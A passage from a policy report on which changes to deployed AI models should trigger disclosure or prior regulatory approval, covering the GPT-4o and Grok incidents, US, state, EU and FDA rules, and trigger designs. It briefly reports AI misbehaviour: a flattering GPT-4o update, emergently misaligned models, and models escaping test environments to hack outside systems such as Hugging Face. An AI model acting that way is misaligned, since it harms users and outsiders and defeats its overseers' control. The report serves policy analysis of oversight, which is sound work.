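| Drift | Probably met, because the tone and style had changed | Met if the prompts resembled real posts on X |
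| Component | Not met by the retrained model, but met by the emergency change to the system prompt | Met, though xAI didn't intend to change the instructions |

For GPT-4o, the triggers would probably have required new documentation but not a full re-evaluation. OpenAI already knew the model's answers had changed, because it had set out to improve the model's personality. The drift test would have confirmed the change without showing that it was harmful. The quick fix that protected users would also have needed its own disclosure.

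The component trigger fits the Grok change well, but a company can disclose only the changes it knows about. To notice this one, xAI would have needed an automatic check on the full set of instructions reaching the model. Even then, the trigger requires a company to disclose the change within a set period, not to delay the release. Only the capability trigger requires new tests, and it depends on results the developer must already have.

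Any fixed set of prompts will also miss some problems. The models that misbehaved only when answering in Python format would have passed a test without prompts that called for that format. Abraham and Bucknall recognise that developers might optimise for a known test, and suggest rotating the prompts or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones.

Users don't necessarily benefit from hearing about every change. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) examines cases in which a system starts answering the same question differently and its users can't work out why. A doctor may have learned over months when to trust a diagnostic tool, and an update can make that experience misleading. But a doctor in an emergency has no time to read technical notes, and frequent trivial notices would make the important ones easy to miss. Ferrario and Hatherley therefore propose thresholds for telling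 different groups about changes that affect how far they should rely on a system. On that view, a complete log of component changes is more useful to an auditor than to most users.

### What a developer can measure before release

The most informative test compares the old and new versions under the same conditions, with the prompt, filters, tools and computing budget that customers will have. The developer should also test several computing budgets and include prompts that resemble the new training data. If an update combines several changes, the developer needs to test them together, because OpenAI's separate tests missed the problem.

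Detecting rare failures takes many samples. If an update makes one answer in 250 dangerous, the chance of seeing no dangerous answer in *n* independent samples is (1 − 1/250)ⁿ. The developer needs about 750 samples to bring that chance down to 5%. With 240 samples, it would miss the problem 38% of the time. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in 2025, so at this failure rate, one answer per user each week would have meant two million dangerous answers a week.

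The developer can also look inside the model. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity, which they called a "toxic persona" feature, that was active in every emergently misaligned model they examined. It sometimes revealed a problem before their ordinary tests did. The feature could give an early warning, but checking it requires access to the model's internals, and a different kind of fault might not activate it.

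Even with these measurements, developers still need judgement to decide what to test. Some of OpenAI's experts noticed that something was wrong but could not say what. A developer can give such impressions weight by deciding in advance who may delay a release because of them, and by recording its reasons if it goes ahead despite them.

### What a regulator could verify independently

A regulator with ordinary API access could send the same prompts every day and look for statistical changes in the answers. That would reveal many unannounced updates without the developer's help. It wouldn't show whether the developer had changed the weights, the system prompt or the routing, and it could miss changes that affect only unusual prompts.

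Officials could use content hashes to check that a company is serving the model it evaluated. A content hash is a short code calculated from a file, and the code changes if anyone alters the file. The hosting company Replicate already identifies each deployment this way. Someone who notes the code during a test can later confirm that the files are identical. A developer could calculate hashes for its weights, prompt and filter settings when it evaluates a model, and give them to the regulator.

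A hash supplied by the developer is only the developer's claim about what is running, unless officials or an independent auditor can inspect the running system. The hash also changes completely when someone corrects a comma in the prompt, so it can prove that two versions differ but not whether the difference matters for safety. To find that out, officials would have to repeat some of the safety tests on the exact version in service, with the same tools and budget as customers.

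Outside tests may also come too late. Grok's faulty instructions were live for 16 hours, so a regulator testing once a week would probably have missed them. To investigate afterwards, officials would need a log of what the company changed and when, and a saved copy of the faulty version to test.

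## Government review before release in the United States

In the United States, federal officials can test some AI models before release, but only if the developer agrees. State laws require developers to publish safety information, and California's law covers changes to models and safety frameworks. None of these measures requires developers to get approval. Three proposals in Congress in December 2026 would let the federal government block a release.

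### The order of 2 June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) gave several agencies 60 days to develop classified tests and design a voluntary framework for working with AI developers.

The tests measure models' "advanced cyber capabilities", and officials use them to set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, consults other officials and decides whether a model is above the threshold, which would make it a "covered frontier model".

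Under the framework, a developer can do three things:

- ask the government whether a model under development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early.

The 30 days therefore come before the release to partners, which may be well before the public release. Suppose a developer plans to release a model to selected companies on 1 March 2027 and to everyone on 1 April. Officials could have access from 30 January. During March, the partners could use the model to look for weaknesses in their own systems before attackers can use it. According to the order, one purpose of the partners' early access is to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

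According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a draft from May gave the government up to 90 days of access, but some industry officials wanted 14.

Under Section 3(c), the order cannot be read to authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The order also has no standard for deciding whether a covered model is safe enough to release. The threshold only determines which models the government wants to see. An aviation authority, by contrast, can check a change against detailed requirements.

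In aviation terms, the order's arrangement is closest to notification beforehand, except that a developer can choose not to notify anyone.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies met their deadline of 1 August. An official confirmed two days later that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House discussed it with technology companies on 4 August.

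The framework was still unpublished in September, when more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked for its release. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the White House had shown the framework to selected companies and had generally left out smaller and open-source developers. The organisations argued that secrecy helps the biggest developers, because they know how the review works and their competitors don't.

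*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026), citing three unnamed people, reports an exemption for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. These models were less capable than the best American ones at the time, so the exemption may have exempted few models above the threshold. But a developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, whereas it can withdraw a faulty update from its own servers. It is unclear how the exemption would apply to a company that trains an open-weight model to be better at hacking and offers the result only through its own API.

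The threshold is secret too. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know in advance whether a model is covered, and that the public has no chance to comment on the criteria, though it usually can when the government sets a standard. A developer can ask for a decision on a particular model, and officials can share their test results. But without knowing the threshold, the developer can't reliably tell how close an update will bring a model to it, so it would have to ask again after every update that might improve the model's hacking capabilities.

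### Whether the government reviews updates

The order doesn't mention updates to a model already in service. It covers "model(s) under development", which could include a new version of an existing model. But the government's access is due to end before the developer gives the model to trusted partners, and developers often send an update straight to all their customers. The order doesn't specify when access would begin in that case, or whether the NSA's decision about one version applies to the next.

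The framework may answer these questions. CBS News describes it as a way of evaluating "new AI models", and neither Stan nor Dahlkamp and colleagues mention updates, so outsiders can't tell whether officials review point releases (minor new versions of a model) or only major launches.

If officials did review updates, the focus on cyber capabilities would still exclude many that matter for safety. The changes discussed earlier would probably have fared as follows:

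| Change | Relevant to the cyber threshold? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's update that made GPT-4o flatter users | Probably not |
| xAI's accidental change to Grok's instructions | Probably not |
| A larger computing budget for the same model | Yes, since AISI found that it lets models complete much longer hacking tasks |
| New tools for running code and browsing the web | Probably |

The third row is a problem for any threshold based on test results. A model might fall below the threshold when tested with a small budget, then exceed it after the developer raises the limit for customers. The weights and name would stay the same, so officials could not detect the change from either.

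The agencies must also "maintain" the tests, so the threshold may move. A model that officials once considered below it could later be above it without having changed.

Another law firm, Pillsbury, advises developers to keep clear records of their capability assessments, security reviews, protective measures and release approvals. These records would be particularly useful for updates, because a developer could use them to show which version officials had seen and what had changed since.

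### The claim that this is approval in practice

Some observers think the government already decides which models developers can release. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, compares three federal proposals. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, which the article describes as "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach".

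The order's text doesn't support this description. A developer can refuse access, or release its model after 30 days even if officials object, and the order sets no penalty. A British airline that skips a required approval, by contrast, can lose its certificate.

But section 3(c) limits only what the order itself authorises. A developer could still promise to wait for the government's agreement, and the framework might include such a promise. Ropes & Gray expects that a voluntary scheme with broad participation could become a standard that companies feel they have to meet, and that those who stay out may face informal pressure. A developer may find it hard to explain why it didn't submit its models if all its main competitors did.

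The best evidence for approval in practice would be a release that a developer delayed or changed because officials objected. Hashim, Irwin and Ford don't give an example, so their description is plausible but unproven. In October, Hashim (2026) had written in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that a draft bill Anthropic was circulating among lawmakers would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. That implies the government already has some legal means of stopping one, but those means can't come from an order that disclaims any licensing power.

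The order does not require prior approval for any new model or update. If a company has joined the framework, however, its compliance staff should check whether it agreed to wait for an answer and whether that agreement covers updates.

### The September accord

On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in "What's In A Name?" (November 2026). Reuters reported the first deadlines in "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor" (December 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

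These commitments could affect how companies manage changes to their models, though they give the government no power over those changes. A standard for internal controls could require a company to log every change to a model in service and name the person who can authorise it. An outside auditor could then compare the log with the system customers are using. Such a check might have caught xAI's accidental change to Grok's prompt.

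An auditor's usefulness depends on what the company has to show them and how often. An auditor who visits once a year and examines only the current version would miss a dangerous update that the company had already withdrawn.

### California's two triggers

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The law has one trigger for safety frameworks and another for models:

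| What changes | Trigger | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | A "material modification" | Publish the new version and a justification within 30 days |
| Model | Release of a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one | Publish a transparency report before or at the time of release |

The first duty applies only to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The second applies to all developers of such models, but only large ones must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments.

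SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company decides when it has modified a model enough to need a new report. This is similar to an approved change procedure in aviation, except that nobody has to approve it. That passage in the published framework is the first place to look when checking how a company classified an update. A company that wrote a very narrow test could comply with its framework and still publish few reports, though the public can read the test and criticise it.

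The dates differ from those in the EU. In the earlier example, a company revised its Framework on 7 June 2027 and released an updated model on 1 September:

| Change | EU Code | California |
|---|---|---|
| Revised Framework, 7 June | AI Office has access by 14 June | Public can read it by 7 July if the revision is material |
| Updated model, 1 September | AI Office has the full report by 7 September | Public can read the transparency report by 1 September if the modification is substantial |

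Officials in Brussels would see the revised Framework about three weeks before the developer had to show it to Californians. For the model update, Californians could see a report before Brussels does, because the Californian report has to be ready by the release. But that report is much less detailed than a Model Report under the Code.

The transparency report is due when a developer makes a model available to others, so using a new version inside the company doesn't trigger it. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, large developers instead have to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. A model could improve considerably between summaries while staff are using it.

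California may go further. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that the state presented proposals in November 2026 for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors at AI companies. An emergency shutdown would be the first Californian measure described here to let officials stop a model rather than only receive information about it.

### New York and Illinois

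In 2025, New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the original RAISE Act, which would have banned large developers from releasing a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would still have judged that risk themselves.

Transformer's *We're in the dumbest timeline* reports that Governor Kathy Hochul proposed in December 2025 to replace RAISE's text with the wording of California's SB 53. SB 53 has no such ban. AI Law Wiki's *News April 2026* (2026) lists amendments to RAISE, numbered S 8828, as signed.

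California's and New York's laws now have much in common. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares both with a federal draft from June 2026. In both states, a catastrophic risk must arise from a single incident, and revenue is used only to decide which developers are large. A company that has classified a change for California has therefore probably done most of the work of classifying it for New York. It should still check New York's amended statute, since many older summaries describe the original bill.

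Illinois has its own law, SB 315. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as dealing with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Global Relay's *Illinois imposes transparency and safety standards on frontier AI* (2026) calls the Illinois law the country's strongest framework for AI accountability and safety so far. Its triggers may differ from those in California's law, so a developer needs to check separately what Illinois counts as a modified model or a material change to a framework.

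In June 2026, federal lawmakers proposed the Great American AI Act, a draft that would have "federalized" the three state laws, according to a document from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). As of December, none of the three main federal proposals would override stronger state laws. If one of them passes, a developer may have to classify the same update under both federal law and each state's law.

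### Three federal proposals

The three proposals have a similar structure. Each would create a regulator in the Department of Commerce, set up a system for evaluating advanced AI, and let the government block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford's comparison shows how they differ:

| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Representative Lori Trahan |
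| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations |
| Who can block a model | The government, by refusing the approval needed for release | The Commerce secretary | The government |
| Federal safety standards | Approval required before release | Models must meet them | None that are binding |

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of these bills with sponsors from both parties. Its sponsors published an outline on 19 November, and a discussion draft followed within about two weeks. Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, in a press release carried by Targeted News Service.

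How well officials would know a model depends partly on who tests it. A government evaluator working inside a company could notice that engineers had changed a model since its last test, while an outside organisation might depend on the company to tell it, as the FAA's certification engineers depended on Boeing to tell them about MCAS. But the government would need many more experts to do the testing itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models, had an annual appropriation of $15 million in June, according to Trahan's office. The June draft would have authorised $100 million.

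#### Use inside the company

Under the SAFE draft, evaluators would test models both before a company uses them internally and before it releases them. Several of the incidents that worried lawmakers happened before release. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) quotes Jacobs on models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". In the EU, lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers such incidents. A rule on internal use would settle that question for the companies it covers, although a model can also escape during testing.

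The MONITOR Act's approval requirement applies to releases. The FRONTIER Act addresses internal use indirectly. The version released in November added catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors, which would happen mostly inside a company. But naming the risk doesn't necessarily require anyone to test a model before the company's researchers start using it.

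#### Modified models

How much the MONITOR Act would slow updates depends on what an approval covers, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford don't discuss. If it covers one exact version, a developer would need a new approval for every retrained model, and perhaps for every new system prompt. If it covers a named product, the developer could change the model substantially under the old approval. A licensing law for AI would need something like aviation's distinction between minor and major design changes.

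The first version of the FRONTIER Act does deal with modification, but only to decide which models the law covers. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the July bill, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including the original training run and "any subsequent substantial modification". Suppose a developer used 9 × 10²⁵ operations for the original run and 2 × 10²⁵ for a substantial modification:

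9 × 10²⁵ + 2 × 10²⁵ = 1.1 × 10²⁶

The model would be covered after the modification. If the developer instead spread the extra training over ten updates, each using 2 × 10²⁴ operations, it could argue that none was substantial and that the total had stayed at 9 × 10²⁵. California's law is harder to avoid this way because, like the EU's, it counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

Once a model is over the threshold, the computation count doesn't help decide which of its updates need a new review. The July bill would have required large developers to have an independent audit every year, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. An update released the week after an audit could therefore be in use for almost a year before the next audit.

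The SAFE draft has an unusual provision that would affect updates even without a definition of a modified model. Under the clause that Hashim, Irwin and Ford quote, CAISI could require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models become more capable, or on the resources they put into developing them. If CAISI limited how much a model's capabilities could grow in six months, three small updates would count together as one large update, as successive weight increases do under EASA's guidance. But capabilities are much harder to measure than weight, and the result could depend on the tests and computing budget that officials chose.

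The same draft would allow CAISI to require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford, the two powers together would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Replacing human reviewers with AI agents, which in this report's terms is a change to the organisation rather than to the product, could then break the rules even if the company hadn't yet changed any model.

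Most of the SAFE draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed it on 1 March 2027, developers could release updates without the new tests until September 2028. The Commerce secretary's emergency power to halt a model would start almost immediately, but for those 18 months the secretary would have to rely mainly on voluntary testing, state disclosures and incident reports to decide when to use it.

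## Choosing which AI changes should wait for a regulator

A law that requires approval before an AI model's release must also specify which later changes need new approval. Requiring it for every reworded system prompt would give officials more applications than they could handle, but requiring it only for new products would have exempted the updates that went wrong at OpenAI and xAI in 2025. Regulators in aviation, medicine and AI already use four approaches to handling changes, which legislators could combine.

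### Four designs

| Design | Existing example | When officials look | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of changes that need approval | An airline's safety policy | Before every listed change | Harmless listed changes wait, and dangerous unlisted ones don't |
| Notice, then selective review | Air traffic control systems | Before the change, if they pick it | Officials choose from the company's own description |
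| Change procedure approved in advance | AI-enabled medical devices in the US | Once, when they approve the procedure | Nobody can plan for every effect of a change |
| Review after release | Updated Model Reports under the Code | Often after customers have the new version | The harm may already have happened |

A European airline works under a fixed list and an approved procedure at the same time, so a legislator can use more than one design. The approved procedure is attractive for AI because developers update models often, and officials can make one careful decision that covers many updates. It's also the hardest of the four designs to write well. Two existing laws show what it involves.

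### How the FDA approves changes that don't exist yet

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software that uses AI. A manufacturer generally needs a new authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress wrote an alternative into law, the predetermined change control plan. If the FDA authorises such a plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new authorisation.

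The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out three parts:

- **Description of modifications:** each planned change, in enough detail to test it, with the expected frequency of updates and whether software will install them automatically.
- **Modification protocol:** how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and roll it out. This part includes acceptance criteria, the results a new version must achieve before release.
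- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of each change alone, and of all of them together.

The FDA's 2025 edition, which is now current, keeps this structure. The guidance is not binding, but the statute behind it is.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is intensive care software that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it on more data to reduce false alarms. Under the plan, false alarms must fall significantly, and the software's sensitivity (the share of real emergencies it detects) must stay within an agreed margin of the original's. The FDA doesn't specify the numbers, but suppose the original detects 90% of emergencies and the margin is two percentage points. The manufacturer can then release a retrained version only if its tests rule out a true sensitivity below 88%, however much false alarms have fallen.

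If a version misses its criteria, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release the version. It may repeat the test only if it finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan.

The FDA also gives examples of changes that fall outside a plan. In one, retrained intensive care software turns out to predict instability before it begins, which the old version couldn't do. To advertise this, the manufacturer needs a new authorisation, because its plan has no method for testing predictions. In another, a manufacturer of ventilator software makes the change it had planned, but needs a new authorisation because it has to use a different reference standard (the benchmark for a correct answer) from the one in its protocol. A manufacturer that departs from its plan and sells the device without a new authorisation generally breaks the law, and the FDA can seek an injunction or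 seize the product.

These plans also limit how far a manufacturer can change a device through a series of small updates. The manufacturer's tests should compare each new version with both the original device and the previous version. In the invented example, suppose sensitivity drops by one point with each update, from 90% to 89%, 88% and then 87%. Each drop is small, but the third update takes the device outside the margin. The manufacturer would generally need the FDA's authorisation to widen the margin in the plan.

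Developers of general-purpose models would find such a plan harder to write. The FDA requires a plan to keep the device within its intended use and recommends that it cover a limited number of specific changes. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, so its developer would have to build the plan around risks, for example by committing not to release any version that gives more help with biological weapons than the one officials examined. Unplanned abilities are also a bigger problem for these models than for medical devices. A device manufacturer can leave a new ability out of its instructions until the FDA has reviewed it, but chatbot users will find a new ability even if nobody advertises it.

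### Substantial modification under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has a related rule for high-risk AI systems, such as those that rank job applicants or serve as medical devices. The provider must first show, through a conformity assessment, that the system meets the Act's requirements. *Article 43* requires a new assessment after any "substantial modification", even if only the current user will use the modified system.

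The definition in *Article 3* covers changes that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) explains that such a change counts as substantial if it affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or modifies the system's intended purpose. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance. Changes to systems that keep learning after release don't count if the provider determined them in advance and assessed them at the start.

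This looks like the FDA's approach, but for most high-risk uses on the Act's list the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, so no outsider has to agree to the planned changes. Schnurr points out that providers can also choose strategically how broad to make the first assessment, since a broader one takes more work at the start but means fewer repeats later.

No one has experience with the rule yet. The EU has postponed the deadline to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for those covered by product safety law, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*.

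Schnurr tests the definition on a retailer that uses AI to screen applications for entry-level jobs:

| Change | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| The retailer also uses it to decide on promotions, adds attendance records and analyses videos of candidates | Probably |
| It retrains the system on the last twelve months of applications | Unclear, since results may shift between demographic groups |
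| It adjusts the scoring weights in the vendor's settings menu | Unclear, although no code or training data has changed |
| The vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the system with a newer version | Depends on whether the first assessment anticipated it |

The last row shows that, under the Act, a new general-purpose model can oblige the vendor of the hiring system to repeat its assessment, but the model's developer faces no equivalent test. Schnurr explains that the rule works by comparing a system with an assessed baseline, which general-purpose systems generally lack. Officials don't approve Model Reports, so legislators who want approved change procedures for these models would have to add an initial approval, at least of the procedure. They would also need a way to measure how far a model has changed from its baseline. The EU's Joint Research Centre (JRC) has explored measuring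 changes in behaviour to decide when a modified general-purpose model counts as a new one.

Even a good change plan covers only one product. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery, and another uses the scores to set alarm thresholds on the ward. Under its change plan, the first system's provider recalibrates it to be more accurate for elderly patients. But the ward system was validated on the old scores, so it may now raise alarms too late, even though it hasn't changed. A change plan for a widely used model should therefore require the provider to notify the companies that build on it, much as air traffic providers must inform the airlines a change affects.

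### What the acceptance criteria would have to cover

A plan protects people only from failures that its criteria measure. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes a hospital system that sorts emergency patients by priority. After a disease outbreak, the provider retrained it overnight for about a month, added fairness constraints and changed how it explained its decisions, and the hospital's engineers modified it too. Its accuracy stayed stable, but its explanations became useless for talking to patients' families, and many clinicians thought it was no longer the system they had started with. All of these updates would have passed under a plan whose only criterion was accuracy.

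Ferrario proposes that an updated system remains the same system if it has the same function, the same commitments (such as accuracy, robustness and fairness) and the same level of performance on them. Read literally, this would make almost every improved system a new one, so a regulator would need to allow some tolerance. The list of commitments is the more useful part, because the provider would have to write down everything an update must not damage.

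Officials could also approve a training procedure, but some of the models it produces may still be unacceptable. In *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) fine-tuned nine language models to detect made-up answers, using four amounts of training data, and repeated each of the 36 combinations 59 times. With one procedure, most runs scored about 0.97, but about one in five fell below the required level, and several did little better than guessing. The runs differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the chance elements of training.

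A regulator that checked one model from this procedure would have approved it about 80% of the time. More runs give better evidence. If a procedure fails 5% of the time, the chance that 59 independent runs all succeed is:

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

Fifty-nine successes in a row are fairly good evidence that the failure rate is below 5%. No developer will train its largest model 59 times, and Choi and colleagues used much smaller ones. But the method is practical for small components, including the classifiers that filter dangerous requests. The method matters for these classifiers because a failed one flags nothing, which looks the same as having nothing to flag. A plan that covers retrained classifiers should require a known failure rate for the training procedure as well as a test of each new classifier.

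### Arguments for prior approval

The risk of irreversible harm is a strong reason to review the publication of weights and large jumps in dangerous capabilities, but a weak reason to review updates in general. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 three US senators were negotiating a power to block unsafe releases. One of them, Ted Cruz, described the subject of the talks as catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. Fines and recalls come too late for that kind of harm, and a developer can't recall published weights at all. Most updates, however, run on the developer's own servers, where the developer can reverse them. OpenAI, for example, restored the previous version of GPT-4o in about a day.

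**Developers also judge their own work.** Amy Klobuchar, another of the Senate negotiators, said that any agreement must make developers work with government experts to verify and test models. The European open letter on enforcing the Code made a similar point. Choi and colleagues explain that whoever trains a model sees every run, including the discarded ones, while the customer sees only the model it receives. But requiring approval doesn't solve this problem. The FAA approved the 737 MAX based on documents that described an older version of MCAS. Officials need their own access to the model, and a law can give them that without making every release wait for approval.

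The people at risk often have no say in the decision. An unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, which was neither a customer nor a partner in the test. Representative Sara Jacobs cites such incidents as a reason for legislation. Opponents of prior approval can answer that other industries handle such harm through liability, which leaves companies free to act and makes them pay for mistakes. The Senate draft contains a version of this, a duty to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Liability works less well when the damage exceeds what a company could ever pay, so the argument for protecting outsiders through prior approval is also strongest for the most severe risks.

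### Arguments against it

**Regulators lack experts.** *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes a "capability-accountability trap". Governments need expertise to regulate complex technology, but the more expert an agency becomes, the harder it is for courts, legislators and the public to check its work. Caputo also notes that the US government is cutting its expert staff. One response is to require approval for very few changes. Another, which Caputo suggests, is to use AI to help officials and their overseers work through large technical records. That could speed up reviews, but someone would also have to check the regulator's AI.

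**There are no settled standards.** Schnurr warns that rigid criteria for modified AI systems may quickly fall out of step with the technology. But if officials can't say what makes a model safe enough, they may approve everything or refuse arbitrarily. The FDA's plans suggest a partial answer, because the manufacturer proposes criteria for its own device and the FDA decides whether they are adequate. Officials still need a general legal test to apply, such as the FDA's "reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness", but not one number that fits every product.

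**Approval delays improvements, including security fixes.** Schnurr argues that a broad definition of substantial modification would discourage companies from improving their systems. The research series behind the paper had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in the question, though Schnurr takes sole responsibility for the views. As an example of slow official procedure, Caputo cites a recent revision of the US air quality standard for fine particles, which took three years to change one number and required officials to process 700,000 comments. A review of one model should be far quicker than a rule for a whole country. An emergency route can handle the most urgent fixes, but ordinary improvements would still wait.

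**Approval favours established companies.** Critics of the secret White House framework made a similar point. A start-up might struggle to pay for months of waiting for approval, while a company with an approved change plan keeps updating its models. Requiring approval only for the most capable models would spare most small companies. The FDA recommends publishing a summary of each change plan, including the planned changes, testing methods and performance requirements, so newcomers can see what officials have accepted.

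**Approval can create false confidence.** Choi and colleagues found that common ways of summarising repeated training runs often approve procedures that fail more often than the user would tolerate. Government approval of such a result would make customers less careful. The best response is to limit each approval to a specific version and set of tools, and to state which risks were tested and when. That helps auditors and business customers more than ordinary users, who rarely read such statements.

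Taken together, the arguments favour requiring a regulator's approval only for a small group of changes that could do severe and lasting harm. Requiring it for routine updates would certainly delay them, and reviewers might contribute little.

### What each trigger would miss

A trigger has to pick out that small group from the many changes developers make. Each of the obvious candidates fails in both directions:

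| Trigger | What it would miss | What it would catch needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| Computation added in training | The three lines that changed Grok's behaviour | A long training run that improves Icelandic |
| Risk threshold crossed | Harms without a threshold, such as GPT-4o's flattery | A model that seems dangerous only because the tests are deliberately cautious |
| Safeguard weakened | A filter that stays the same while attackers learn to evade it | A filter corrected so that it stops refusing chemistry homework |
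| New tools or autonomy | Tools that customers connect themselves | A calculator |
| Wider access | A dangerous model that a few people misuse | A launch in one more country |
| Internal use | A model that escapes during testing, before staff start using it | Every experimental version that researchers try |
| Loosened Framework | A Framework that was vague from the start | A clarification that removes a contradiction |

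Computation is the easiest of these to measure, and officials could check it without judging the model. But it is a poor measure of safety, and a developer can divide the work into smaller updates. Schnurr suggests periodically reassessing whether a series of small updates has added up to a substantial modification. These reviews would catch gradual changes without delaying any single update, but they could come months after the damage.

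New tools deserve attention even if the model stays the same. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI that controls robots, concludes that nobody can presume evidence for one configuration still holds after a material change, and lists tools and the range of tasks among the factors that alter risk. A chatbot that can only write text may give someone bad code. If it can also run the code on a company's servers, the same mistake takes effect before a person has read it. A workable trigger for approval would therefore depend on what a tool lets the model do without a person's agreement, such as spending money, changing files or contacting outside systems, and would not apply to a calculator.

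Wider access and internal use are hard to tell apart. Schnurr lists several common forms of testing that fall between them: putting unreleased models on public comparison websites, sending them to a random selection of existing users, and offering private previews to business customers. If only a full commercial launch triggers review, a model could have many thousands of users before officials see it. But requiring review for every outside test may lead developers to test less with real users, who sometimes notice problems that the company's own tests miss.

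Caputo proposes a different kind of trigger for AI that government agencies use. An update would need a new official procedure when it amounts to amending the rule that the system applies. If an agency's updated model rejects benefit claims that the old one would have accepted, the rule has in effect changed, even if the technical change was tiny. This trigger is closer to what people care about than one based on computation. It works for an agency because each system applies a particular rule, and officials can compare decisions before and after an update. A general-purpose model applies no particular rule, so its regulator would have to choose which behaviour to compare.

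No single trigger is good enough, but combinations do better. A rule could require approval if a change affects a model in the highest risk tier and also weakens a safeguard, lets the model act without a person's agreement, or makes its weights impossible to recall. Changing the chemistry homework filter on a model in a lower tier would then need no approval. But legislators would have to set a minimum definition of the highest tier for all companies, or companies could avoid review by setting the threshold so high that their models never reach it.

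### Sorting eleven changes

In the following table, a change would need prior approval only if it is hard to undo or removes a protection that the earlier risk assessment relied on, and only if officials have something definite to check. "High-risk model" here means a model above such a common minimum.

| Change | Design | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing the weights of a high-risk model | Prior approval | Nobody can withdraw them afterwards |
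| First public release of a model in a higher risk tier than any before it | Prior approval | Past experience is a poor guide, and the possible harm is severe |
| Removing a safeguard that a high-risk model's report relies on | Prior approval | The reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold |
| Giving one executive a committee's power to accept risks | Prior approval | It affects every later decision, and officials can check it without judging a model |
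| Relaxing a risk threshold in the Framework | Notice, then selective review | It may matter a great deal, but officials lack a standard for refusing |
| Letting a model run code and browse the web | Notice, then selective review | The danger depends on the model and on the limits around the tools |
| Giving staff a much more capable model for research | Notice, then selective review | Outsiders can't see it, but approval of every experiment would stop the research |
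| Monthly retraining by the same method | Approved procedure | The developer can set tests and margins in advance |
| Rewording the system prompt | Approved procedure | It happens often, and automated tests can run on every edit |
| Releasing a smaller, cheaper version that scores no higher on dangerous tasks | Review after release | The developer can withdraw it, and a close comparison exists |
| Blocking a newly discovered attack on a safeguard | Emergency route | Waiting leaves the weakness open |

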